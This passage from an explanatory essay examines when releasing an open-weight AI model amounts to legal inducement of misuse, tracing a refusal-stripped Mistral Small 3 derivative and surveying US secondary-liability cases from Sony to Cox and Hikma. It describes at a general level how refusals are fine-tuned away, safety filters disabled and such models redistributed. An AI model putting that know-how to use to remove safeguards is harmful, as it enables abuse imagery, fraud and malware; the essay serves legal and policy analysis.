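# When the release of an open-weight AI model becomes inducement to misuse

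## How open-weight models are released, altered and shared

An open-weight model is an AI model whose learned parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Meta, Alibaba, Mistral AI and OpenAI publish models this way, and people build on them for translation, medical note-taking, art and software. Some people adapt image models to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means sexual images made or shared without the consent of the person shown. People also adapt language models to help with fraud or malware. Whoever makes the fake image or sends the fraudulent message is plainly responsible for it. It is much less settled whether the organisation that trained the model, the person who altered it or the platform that stored the file is also responsible. One way they can become responsible is through inducement, which means taking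 affirmative steps to encourage others to commit a wrong.

### One model from release to application

In January 2025 the French company Mistral AI released a language model with 24 billion parameters under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Its announcement, *Mistral Small 3* (2025), described the weights as "free to modify and use in any capacity". The company suggested fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, to specialise it in legal advice, medical diagnostics or technical support. It also invited readers to start "hacking Mistral Small 3 today and making it better".

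A commercial AI service commissioned a version of the model altered to stop it refusing harmful requests, a kind of change the announcement had not mentioned. The security firm 10a Labs traced the altered model's spread in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which gives its reported refusal rate as 2.2%. Volunteers compressed the altered model and uploaded 73 repackaged copies to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. On the code-sharing site GitHub, 77 projects use either the altered model or the service's paid interface. They include chatbots, coding assistants, security tools and at least one clone of a chatbot known for criminal use. Because the count combines both kinds of access, fewer than 77 projects may run the downloaded weights.

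After the release, no step in this chain needed Mistral AI's permission, and the company need not have heard of any of them.

The same kind of chain produces much ordinary software. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and described one IBM language model with 146 derivatives, or altered versions, over five generations. Eighteen descended directly from IBM's release, and thirteen of those were compressed copies.

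### What people do to the weights

A model's weights are numbers, set during training through a very long series of small adjustments. A language model converts text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication by its weights, and produces a probability for each possible next word fragment. The weights encode everything the model can do, including its trained tendency to decline certain requests. The file contains no separate set of rules that a developer could amend later.

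Fine-tuning further adjusts a trained model's weights using new examples, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. A law firm might use contracts as the examples, while someone else might use responses that comply with requests the original model would refuse. The procedure is the same in both cases, so knowing that someone fine-tuned a model reveals little about their purpose.

An adapter, often called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), stores the changes separately and leaves the base model unchanged. Suppose one layer holds a grid of weights, W, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. Training the adapter produces two thin grids, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096), which together hold about 131,000 numbers. The computer runs the model with W + BA in place of W. The adapter is useless without the base model, but it is under 1% of the layer's size, and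 people can make and share such files in large numbers. One adapter might enable an image model to produce a style of watercolour, and another might enable it to produce a particular person's face.

Merging combines two or more models of the same design, in the simplest case by averaging their corresponding weights. The merged model can have one original model's lack of refusals and another's stronger reasoning.

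Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer binary digits (bits). At the usual 16 bits per weight, Mistral AI's 24-billion-parameter model takes up about 48 gigabytes. On launch day, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted a 14-gigabyte download, which is under five bits per weight, through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine. Mistral AI said that a quantized copy would run on a single gaming graphics card or a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. Hugging Face advises developers to upload quantized versions for users with limited computing power. Quantization is routine, and it also lets people without special hardware run models whose refusals have been removed.

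### What each party can see and control

The parties differ most in what they can still do once the files are public.

| Party | Role | What it can see after release | What it can still control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Trains the base model and publishes the weights | Download counts and public derivatives, but no private use | Its future models and its own hosted service |
| Fine-tuner | Alters the model for some purpose | Its own training examples and any public feedback | Its own upload and description |
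| Redistributor | Compresses and re-uploads other people's derivatives | Names, descriptions and users' requests | Which models it converts and keeps online |
| Host | Stores, lists and serves the files | Files, descriptions, accounts and download logs | Listing, search, access conditions and removal |
| Application operator | Puts the model before users | Prompts and outputs, if it runs the model on its own servers | Filters, account bans and the design of the product |

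OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access. A developer's real control therefore comes before release, when it chooses the training data, tests and safeguards. Before releasing these models, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one as an attacker might and measured how dangerous it became in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

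Hosts keep more control over a released model than developers do, because they can delist it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, describes delisting as a significant barrier to casual malicious users. Motivated ones can still find copies that somebody has saved or re-uploaded elsewhere.

A host may also not know exactly what it stores. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that uploaders fill in the fields that record a model's parent and licence. *modelDNA* (2026) counts 2.9 million model repositories on the site, describes their lineage as "almost entirely on the honor system", and cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of models have no documented parent. It proposes inferring parentage from samples of the weights, while taking care to avoid false accusations. If such tools work at scale, how much a host knows about a file's origins will depend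 partly on how thoroughly it checks.

Demand is easier for a host to observe. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analyzed Hugging Face logs covering 2.2 billion downloads and found that three groups that mainly repackage models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Redistributors differ in what they know. 10a Labs found one that picked out models whose descriptions advertised the removal of refusals. Another had converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and only about 6% of its output consisted of models with refusals removed. Although both performed the same technical act, only the first had evidently sought out such models.

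### Why licences and safety filters bind weakly

Apache 2.0 does not restrict what a model is used for, so nobody in the Mistral chain broke the licence by removing refusals. Some other licences do restrict use. The *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* lets people distribute derivatives under their own terms, provided those terms repeat its use restrictions, so on paper the restrictions also apply to derivatives.

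In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024), a computer scientist and a law professor, doubt that licence restrictions on how a model is used are widely enforceable under American law. A licence permits something that copyright would otherwise forbid, so if weights are functional products of a training process and attract no copyright, there may be nothing to license. The terms might survive as a contract, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and a person who gets the file from a stranger may have agreed to nothing. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no developer had sought damages or an injunction over such terms, even though licences for Stable Diffusion, a widely used open-weight image generator, would prohibit using it to make NCII and people were openly doing so. The San Francisco City Attorney, however, did sue the operators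 of websites that misused open models.

Use restrictions also tend to disappear from licence labels as models are reused. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced these labels from datasets to models to applications. AI-specific licences, which carry use restrictions, survived only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. An earlier, broader audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that 35.5% of such steps replaced restrictive clauses with permissive terms. The 2026 study examined labels, not full legal texts, and in both studies an application's label may cover only its own code. A missing restriction therefore does not prove a breach, but it does mean that the next user sees no restriction.

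Users of an open-weight model can remove a safety filter that runs separately from it. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a classifier, a second program that checked images for sexual content and blocked those it flagged. The image model ran well without it. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that users could trivially disable the filter, and calls usage terms "effectively unenforceable" for an open-weight model. The paper contrasts Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 2, which OpenAI had released four months earlier and kept on its own servers. OpenAI could therefore filter prompts and images and suspend accounts, and Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used DALL-E 2 at scale to make intimate images of particular people.

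Keeping the weights private does not always prevent misuse, however. In late 2025, users of Grok, a closed system from Elon Musk's company xAI, made up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour. But the operator of a closed system, unlike the developer of an open-weight model, can change it for every user within a day.

Refusals trained into the weights are only slightly harder to remove than a filter. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for under $200 of computing.

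### Who answers for a wrong

Secondary liability is legal responsibility for a wrong committed by someone else, who is directly liable for it. *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes its two main forms in American copyright law. Contributory liability applies to a party that intentionally induces or encourages the wrong. Vicarious liability applies to a party that profits directly from the wrong and could have supervised the wrongdoer, even if it didn't know about the particular act. For instance, a concert hall's owner may be liable for infringing performances on its stage.

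A developer can be directly liable for what its model generates, even when someone else is using the model. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, an English court considered generated images that reproduced Getty's watermark. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the judge found trade mark infringement in limited circumstances and held the developer responsible, rather than the user who typed the prompt, because the developer controlled the training data. The developer was liable for its own infringement, so it did not matter whether it had encouraged anyone else to infringe.

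Secondary liability depends heavily on state of mind, and the law distinguishes three things that everyday talk conflates: knowledge, intent and negligence. For example, a host that stores adapters for image models might know in a general way that some of them depict real people without consent. If a victim reports one file, the host's knowledge becomes specific. Neither kind of knowledge is intent, which means aiming at the misuse and which courts usually infer from conduct. If the host advertised the reported file as a way to undress one's classmates, that would be strong evidence of intent. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm, where the law imposes a duty to take care. A host that never gave victims a way to report files might be negligent even if it wished no harm to anyone. But a host is not negligent merely because it failed to prevent misuse. It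 must have had a duty of care, and the missing precaution must have been reasonable to expect.

Much criticism of open-weight releases is about negligence rather than inducement. Kamachee and colleagues, for example, argue that developers who release poorly safeguarded video models "foreseeably contribute" to harm. This is a charge of carelessness, which doesn't require showing that any developer wanted the harm. Inducement requires more. In American copyright law, the Supreme Court confirmed in March 2026 that supplying a service to the public while knowing that some will misuse it is not enough.

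The intent must also be directed at a wrong. Mistral AI encouraged people to alter its model, which is very different from encouraging them to abuse it. The service that commissioned the version with refusals removed wanted a model that complies, and a novelist or a security tester may want one too. Wanting compliance is not the same as wanting fraud, though the distinction weakens if the seller's advertising dwells on fraud or the product is good for little else. Each act by a developer, fine-tuner, redistributor or host therefore has to be examined separately to decide whether it turns the supply of a model into encouragement of a wrong.

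A developer that encouraged nobody to misuse its model is not liable for inducement, but it may still have been negligent in what it released, or be directly liable for what the model produces. A host may have a statutory duty to remove a file it never promoted.

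## Supplying a general-purpose tool while knowing some will misuse it

Anyone who publishes a capable model can be almost certain that some people who download it will misuse it. Suppliers of other general-purpose products have long been in the same position. Five US Supreme Court cases since 1984 show how far such knowledge makes a supplier responsible for what its customers do. The suppliers of video recorders, guns, internet access and social media platforms won their cases, and the maker of deep fryers lost.

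### Video recorders and lawful uses

When Sony sold the Betamax, the first video recorder for home use, Universal and Disney argued that people were using it to copy their broadcasts and that Sony was liable for supplying the means. A trial judge ruled for Sony, but an appeals court ruled for the studios. According to *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026), the justices first voted 5–4 against Sony, then reheard the case and ruled 5–4 in its favour in January 1984 because Justice O'Connor had changed her mind. About 800,000 recorders were in use in the United States at the time of the trial, and Sony and its competitors had sold about 10 million by the time the case reached the Court.

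The majority borrowed a rule from patent law about "staple articles of commerce", meaning ordinary goods with many uses. Under it, the seller of copying equipment is not liable for its buyers' infringement if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Court found two such uses. Some copyright owners, including the major sports leagues and the children's presenter Fred Rogers, were happy for people to record their programmes and watch them later. Recording a programme to watch later was also fair use, and therefore lawful, when the owner had not given permission. The majority wanted copyright owners to have real protection, but not control over trade in products that people also use lawfully.

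The word "capable" in the Sony test favours suppliers, because a product can pass even if many buyers misuse it. But the threshold was never exact. Ochoa points out that the Sony opinion worded the test in three ways, one of which refers to products "widely used" for legitimate purposes. A general-purpose language or image model would pass all three. In Grokster (2005), where file-sharing companies had courted infringing users, the Court explained that the Sony rule only stops judges from inferring bad intent from a product's design or distribution alone. It does not protect a supplier when other evidence shows that intent.

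### Deep fryers and wilful blindness

A supplier might try to avoid liability by making sure it never finds out about misuse. The Court dealt with this tactic in Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a patent case. The French company SEB had patented a deep fryer with a cool outer surface. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong that had no US patent markings and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but did not mention that the design was a copy. The lawyer missed SEB's patent. Pentalpha sold the fryers to American retailers, and SEB sued it for inducing them to infringe.

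The Court held that inducing patent infringement requires knowledge that the encouraged acts infringe a patent. Ignoring a known risk is not enough. But wilful blindness can substitute for knowledge when a defendant believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids learning it. The Court distinguished this from recklessness, which means knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk, and from negligence. Pentalpha met the test for wilful blindness. The justices could see no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

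Justice Kennedy dissented. He argued that wilful blindness is not knowledge, because someone can think a fact probable and still conclude that it is false, and that judges should not widen a statute by analogy. He also objected that the Court appeared to approve the doctrine for every federal crime that requires knowledge without hearing from criminal defence lawyers.

A model developer that never searches for abusive derivatives is at most careless. One that receives credible reports of abuse and orders its staff to delete them unread looks more like Pentalpha, because it is deliberately avoiding knowledge. Even then, wilful blindness only substitutes for knowledge. Pentalpha had also encouraged the retailers' sales, and a developer that encouraged no misuse would still lack that element of inducement.

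### What aiding and abetting requires

Aiding and abetting means helping someone commit a wrong while wanting it to succeed. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), victims of an ISIS attack in Istanbul sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a federal statute that allows claims against anyone who aids an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The victims said that ISIS recruited and raised money on the platforms, and that the companies knew and did little to stop it.

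The Court rejected the claim unanimously, for reasons set out in Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*. Aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and it must be in a particular wrongful act, here the Istanbul attack. General help to ISIS as an organisation was too remote. The platforms' algorithms had recommended ISIS content to some users, but they sorted all content the same way, so the Court considered this passive assistance. It was also reluctant to punish "mere passive nonfeasance", a failure to act where the law imposes no duty to.

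Two years later the Court applied the same ideas to a physical product. Mexico had sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they knowingly supplied dealers who sold to drug cartels. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of Justice Kagan's opinion. Under that opinion, a merchant who sells on the open market becomes liable for misuse by taking steps to "promote" the crime and "make it his own", not merely because some misuse is certain.

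Kagan illustrated the difference with Direct Sales, a 1943 case in which the Court upheld the criminal conviction of a mail-order pharmacy that knew a doctor was buying morphine for illegal use and worked to sell him more. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. The pharmacy sold this small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, gave him special discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods. The Bureau of Narcotics had already warned the pharmacy that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source.

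Mexico did not allege anything like that. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who sold to dealers, some of whom sold to traffickers. Mexico did not identify those dealers, and it said the manufacturers treated them the same as other dealers. Its complaints about design and marketing failed too. Cartels liked military-style rifles and guns with Spanish names, but so did many law-abiding buyers. The manufacturers had not made serial numbers impossible to deface, but no federal law required them to.

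Knowing about misuse in general and doing nothing is therefore not enough to make a supplier an accomplice. The supplier has not connected itself to any particular wrong, and it has given the wrongdoer no help that it does not give everyone else. The Court accepted that both the platforms and the gun makers could have done more to prevent harm. It did not think this made them participants, because otherwise almost any seller of ordinary goods could be an accomplice to customers who misuse them.

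### Internet access and the Cox ruling

Cox Communications knew much more than the gun makers did. It sells internet access, and in 2013 and 2014 record labels sent it notices identifying accounts that people were using to share music illegally. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* reports that Cox received at least 163,148 notices and cut off 32 subscribers for infringement. Ochoa adds that over the same two years Cox cut off hundreds of thousands of subscribers for not paying their bills.

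A jury found Cox both vicariously and contributorily liable and awarded $1 billion, or just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. The appeals court rejected vicarious liability because subscribers paid a flat fee, so Cox did not profit directly from their infringement. It upheld contributory liability, reasoning that Cox had traced repeated infringement to particular accounts and kept serving them because it wanted the revenue.

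On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that judgment. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or that the service is "tailored to that infringement", meaning that it has no substantial lawful use. Neither was true of Cox, which had sent warnings and suspended accounts, and whose internet service has many lawful uses.

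For decades the lower courts had used a broader rule that held people liable if they knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. The Supreme Court rejected that rule. Ochoa thinks the majority overlooked the difference between a product and a service. Sony sold a recorder and had no further contact with the buyer, whereas Cox could stop serving an account at any time. This criticism is hard to apply to downloaded weights, because a developer that has published a file is much more like Sony than Cox.

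Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but not with limiting liability to two routes. She would have kept aiding and abetting available in copyright cases, and she noted that the common law sometimes infers intent when a person acts despite being substantially certain of the consequences. Cox lacked that certainty about any particular person. After three notices about a family's connection, it would still not know who in the house had infringed, or whether a neighbour had the Wi-Fi password. It would know even less about who had infringed on connections that served universities, hospitals and smaller internet providers.

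Sotomayor's approach would leave room for a claim against a supplier who knowingly helps an identifiable wrongdoer, but it might not leave room for much more. In Tushnet's *IPSC Breakout Session 1 Copyright Secondary Liability*, which records scholars' talks and discussion at a 2026 conference, Jim Gibson observes that she also requires intent to help the wrongdoer. On his reading, this requirement limits future claims more than the number of permitted routes to liability does. Pamela Samuelson, who called the majority opinion "lazy" and preferred Sotomayor's, expects courts to weaken the intent requirement over time.

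### Whether platforms still have a reason to police misuse

Techdirt's *With Cox V. Sony The Supreme Court Provides Yet Another Internet-Protecting Decision* (2026) welcomed the outcome. Others approved of the result but not the reasoning. Bloomberg Government's *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* agreed that intent was the right focus, but faulted the Court for ignoring decades of lower-court decisions. Ochoa would have preferred Sotomayor's approach, but he concedes that the majority's rule is clear and should be fairly easy to apply. He also thinks losing internet access is too harsh a penalty for alleged infringement.

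Sotomayor's main practical objection was that the ruling weakens internet companies' incentive to act against infringement. Since 1998 the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) has protected these companies from damages if they adopt a policy of cutting off repeat infringers and, in the case of hosts, remove material when a copyright owner complains. Sotomayor argued that a company that is not liable anyway does not need this protection, and that the ruling therefore "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence". The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress might watch whether companies stop complying, and says that it could make some of the requirements mandatory.

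The objection applies most strongly to companies that only carry traffic. Ochoa expects hosts to keep removing files, because they store the copies themselves and may be directly or vicariously liable for infringement regardless of intent. Samuelson also thinks many reasons to comply remain. The ruling also gives companies a reason to make at least some effort, because the justices counted Cox's warnings and suspensions as evidence that it had not encouraged infringement.

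A federal court in California relied on that point less than a week later, in a case against Twitter, now called X. A photographer said Twitter had ignored more than 100 of his takedown notices (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox*, 2026). The court let his claims proceed, noting that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. This is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the Supreme Court's opinion, under which, as Ochoa says, even knowledge of specific infringing files is not inducement unless the company also promotes infringement. If other courts follow the California judge, a host that ignores precise complaints will face more legal risk than one that handles them badly.

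Copyright is an awkward tool for many victims of non-consensual intimate imagery. The photographer usually owns a photo's copyright, so the person shown may have no right to send a DMCA notice.

### The first rulings on generative AI

Plaintiffs suing AI companies reacted quickly to the new intent standard. The New York Times dropped its claim that OpenAI contributed to infringement by others after OpenAI argued that the newspaper could not meet the standard, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026). Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies news plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) reports that in August the judge refused to let The New York Times and the Daily News add new contributory theories against Microsoft. Another publisher in the litigation had already withdrawn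 its contributory claim against both companies.

Authors alleged that NVIDIA's toolkit for building language models included scripts that downloaded and prepared a dataset containing pirated books. NVIDIA compared the toolkit to Cox's internet service, since both have many lawful uses, but the claim targeted only the scripts. On 5 May 2026 the court refused to dismiss it because the scripts, as the authors described them, plausibly had no lawful use. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz stress that the judge had to assume the allegations were true, so NVIDIA may still win on the facts. The ruling matters for open-weight releases because developers rarely publish weights alone, and a claimant could target an accompanying script or adapter instead of the general-purpose model.

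The image-generation company Midjourney has asked a court to apply the Cox ruling to a claim by Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, the studios replied that the Supreme Court left room for claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement. Midjourney runs its model on its own servers, so a decision would not settle how the law treats a developer that gives its weights away.

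In an older but closer case, artists suing over Stable Diffusion persuaded a court in 2024 to let claims of induced infringement go ahead against Runway AI, one of the companies behind the model. IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024) reports that the judge relied partly on evidence that typing an artist's name into Runway's products produced imitations of that artist's work. Such evidence shows what a model can do, but after the Cox ruling it seems unlikely to prove intent by itself. Public statements by company executives, also cited in the case, still might.

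Meta publishes open weights and also faces contributory infringement claims, but these concern its own conduct. Authors accuse it of passing pirated books to other people while downloading them for training (Ritti and Whitford, 2026, *Cox ruling in US clouds contributory infringement claims against AI companies*). None of these cases has yet produced a ruling on a developer whose published weights someone else altered for abuse.

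### A developer that releases a model and says nothing

Suppose a company publishes an image model and recommends it for advertising and product design, without mentioning sexual images. Six months later, a newspaper reports that teenagers have used altered versions of the model to make fake nudes of their classmates. The company's managers read the article and do nothing.

Under the Supreme Court's reasoning, the company neither induced nor aided the abuse. The model has substantial lawful uses, and when the company released it, the managers knew at most that some unknown people would misuse it. Reading an article later did not assist the abuse. Several independent people, such as a fine-tuner, a redistributor and an app operator, may also stand between the company and the teenagers, much as distributors and dealers stood between the gun makers and the cartels. Vicarious liability does not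 fit either, because the company cannot supervise what people do with a downloaded file and does not profit directly from the abuse when the download is free.

Sotomayor would infer intent from substantial certainty, but in her opinion the certainty has to concern a particular user. A developer whose model is downloaded millions of times may be certain that some users will abuse it without knowing which ones. Car makers and telephone companies have the same statistical knowledge about their customers. If that knowledge amounted to intent, the law would treat every successful general-purpose product as a deliberate contribution to crime.

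If the company leaves the model on its download page after reading the article, every later download is a new act of supply, made with more knowledge than the company had at launch. Under the Cox ruling this still appears to be lawful, because the managers' knowledge remains general and the company offers the same file to everyone. That would change if a customer explained that he ran a website for undressing photographs of real women, and the company's engineers then helped him tune the model for it. They would know who was misusing the model and how, and they would be giving him special help, as the pharmacy did with its doctor.

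### Wrongs outside copyright law

The Cox ruling does not directly govern claims over NCII, fraud or CSAM, because these are not copyright wrongs. Its reasoning is also hard to extend to them. Justice Thomas relied on the Copyright Act's silence about liability for other people's infringement, on copyright's "historic kinship" with patent law, and on the Court's unwillingness to go beyond its own copyright precedents. None of these bears on whether someone helped a fraudster. Even trade mark law, which is closely related to copyright, has a different rule. Since 1982 a manufacturer has been liable if it continues to supply someone whom it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing a trade mark. Ochoa notes that this is close to the standard the Court has now rejected for copyright, and predicts that defendants will challenge it.

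The terrorism and gun cases are better guides, because in both the Court drew on general principles of aiding and abetting. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2023) expected courts to cite Taamneh widely in criminal as well as civil cases. Wilful blindness was originally a criminal-law doctrine, and the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) noted that the Global-Tech test for it could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge. A prosecutor who accused a developer of aiding the production of CSAM would therefore probably have to show that the developer meant to help, not just that it knew some users were offenders. But a developer that had deliberately avoided learning what a particular customer was doing could not safely plead ignorance.

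Civil claims over NCII and fraud are less predictable. Many arise under state law, and state courts may find the Supreme Court's reasoning persuasive but are not bound by it when interpreting their own common law. In separate opinions, Justice Jackson called the Taamneh ruling narrow and, in the gun case, left open whether similar business practices could amount to aiding and abetting under other statutes or the common law. Transnational Litigation Blog suggests that a bank might fare worse than a social media platform because it knows more about its customers. By the same logic, a firm that fine-tunes models for individual customers is more exposed than one that publishes a file for anyone to download.

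In the gun case, Mexico had to prove aiding and abetting because a federal statute shields gun makers from most lawsuits over criminal misuse of their products. Proving negligence would not have been enough, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. The statute does not cover AI developers. Mark McKenna, Laura Heymann and Alfred Yen argue, in the talk that Tushnet records, that ordinary tort law can hold people responsible for carelessly exposing someone to a third party's wrong. In one of their examples, a landlord whose negligence exposes tenants to assault is liable for the negligence, not the assault, so the remedies differ and exclude punitive damages.

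Legislatures can also make a particular kind of supply unlawful in itself. A court would then not need to decide whether the supplier took part in someone else's wrongdoing, although the statute might still require knowledge or intent.

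## When marketing becomes encouragement

Sony's advertisements urged people to buy a Betamax to "record favorite shows" or "build a library". The Supreme Court saw no encouragement to infringe in either phrase, because people could do both things lawfully. In MGM v. Grokster (2005) the Court considered two file-sharing companies whose advertising was much harder to explain as promoting lawful use. Its decision is still the main American authority on when a supplier's words make it responsible for what its customers do.

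### The campaign for Napster's users

Grokster and StreamCast gave away programs that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. No files passed through the companies' own servers, so neither company knew when somebody copied a particular song, but both knew that infringement was common. According to the opinion, which WIPO reproduces, people had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the software. A statistician working for the film studios found that nearly 90% of the files available on one of the networks were copyrighted. The companies disputed that figure but conceded that most downloads infringed copyright.

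Two lower courts had ruled for the companies because the software also had lawful uses and the companies lacked timely knowledge of specific infringements. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that anyone who distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement. A claimant can prove that object through "clear expression or other affirmative steps". Knowing about infringement is not enough, and neither are ordinary services such as technical support and product updates.

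Three kinds of evidence persuaded the Court that the companies had this object. The most important was that they had tried to attract people who were already infringing. When a lawsuit threatened to close Napster, an earlier file-sharing service, StreamCast gave Napster's users a compatible program and used it to promote its own software. One of its draft advertisements read, "When the lights went off at Napster . . . where did the users go?" StreamCast's chief technology officer said the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued", for the publicity. Grokster put codes in its website so that people searching for Napster would find it, and its newsletter promoted access to popular copyrighted music. Both companies answered emails from users who wanted help playing copyrighted films they had downloaded.

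The Court also noted that neither company had tried to build a filter. StreamCast had turned down another firm's offer to help monitor infringement, and had blocked the internet addresses of organisations it suspected of monitoring its network. But the Court added in a footnote that if a product has substantial lawful uses and there is no other evidence of intent, courts cannot find the supplier liable merely for failing to prevent infringement.

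Finally, the companies sold advertising that appeared while people used the software, so their income rose with use, and most use was infringing. The Court said that this alone would not justify inferring unlawful intent either.

A developer that releases an image model without a filter and profits from its popularity resembles Grokster in two respects, but these cannot support liability on their own. A claimant would still need evidence of something like the marketing campaign aimed at former Napster users.

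A claimant might find evidence of purpose in the developer's internal records. StreamCast may never have published the advertisements that the Court quoted, but the justices still thought they revealed its purpose. By the same reasoning, messages in which a developer's staff discussed winning over the customers of a banned "nudify" app, which makes fake nudes from ordinary photographs, would be evidence even if the public model page were bland. Once a claimant proves the purpose, distributing the product is itself wrongful, so the claimant does not appear to need proof that a particular infringer saw a particular advertisement, though somebody must actually have infringed.

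### A drug label that left things out

Grokster's campaign was so blatant that the Court did not need to decide how clear the encouragement has to be. It returned to that question in Hikma v. Amarin, a patent case it decided unanimously on 4 June 2026.

Amarin sells Vascepa, a purified fish-oil drug that American regulators approved in 2012 for patients with very high levels of certain blood fats. In 2019 they approved a second use, reducing the risk of heart disease in some patients who take statins. When Hikma launched a cheaper generic version, only the second use was still under patent. Hikma left that use off its label, as American law allows, creating what the industry calls a "skinny label". But doctors and pharmacists often substitute a generic for the original drug whatever the patient's condition. According to Marquette Law School's *The Skinny-Label Case*, the patented use accounted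 for more than 75% of Vascepa's sales. Hikma could therefore expect many patients to take its product for the patented use, much as the developer of a general-purpose model can expect some misuse.

Amarin argued that Hikma had gone further and encouraged that use through four sets of materials. The law firm Cooley describes the materials and the Court's response.

| Material | What Amarin objected to | Why the objection failed |
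|---|---|---|
| Drug label | It dropped a statement that the effect on heart disease was unknown, and kept a study that included patients on statins | The law required the label to match Vascepa's current one except for the patented use |
| Patient leaflet | It warned people with heart disease about side effects, and noted that doctors sometimes prescribe medicines for unlisted purposes | These were "implausibly roundabout" ways to encourage anybody |
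| Website | It listed the drug under a broader condition than the approved one | This named a category, like calling a leukaemia drug a "cancer drug", and the site said the generic had fewer approved uses than Vascepa |
| Press releases | They used the phrase "generic Vascepa", quoted Vascepa's total sales and did not mention the limited approval | The phrase was a normal trade description, the sales figures were too vague and silence is not an active step |

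The appeals court had let the case proceed because a doctor could plausibly read these materials as encouragement to prescribe the generic for the patented use. Justice Jackson's opinion rejected that approach. She distinguished statements "designed to stimulate" infringement from the much larger group that merely could (Fed Circuit Blog, 2026). Platt, in *The Critical Footnote in the Supreme Court’s Hikma Pharmaceuticals Decision*, highlights a footnote in which the Court told judges to ask whether the defendant actively encouraged infringement, "not merely how others may understand those statements".

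The Court rejected Hikma's argument that inducement must always be express. Encouragement may be implicit, as long as it is affirmative and "clear" to the relevant audience.

How the audience understands the marketing matters. A phrase that means nothing to a judge may be an obvious offer to members of a forum who use it as slang for fake nudes, and a claimant could call witnesses to explain the slang. But evidence that some readers took a sentence as an invitation would not be enough if the writer had an ordinary reason for including it.

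The Court ruled on the complaint alone, before any trial. Claimants usually see a company's internal emails only after a judge has allowed their case to proceed. If the company's public statements are too vague to support a claim, a claimant may never find out whether it has emails like StreamCast's.

In *Supreme Court Holds That To State A Claim For Inducing Patent Infringement* (2026), Mayer Brown expects the Hikma ruling, which relies heavily on the copyright case Grokster, to affect copyright claims too. In *High Court's 'Skinny Label' Ruling Boosts Patent Case Defenses* (2026), Bloomberg Government says technology companies may be able to use the ruling when accused of encouraging patent infringement. Neither Hikma nor Grokster strictly governs claims over fraud or NCII, but a court looking for a test of encouragement in those fields would probably start with them.

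### A media player advertised for pirated films

European copyright law can treat a supplier that promotes misuse as a direct infringer. Jack Wullems, a Dutch trader, sold the Filmspeler, a media player that connected a television to the internet. He had loaded it with open-source software and unaltered add-ons written by other people. Some add-ons linked to licensed material, and others linked to sites that streamed films without the copyright owners' permission. Wullems advertised that buyers could easily watch unauthorised online material for free.

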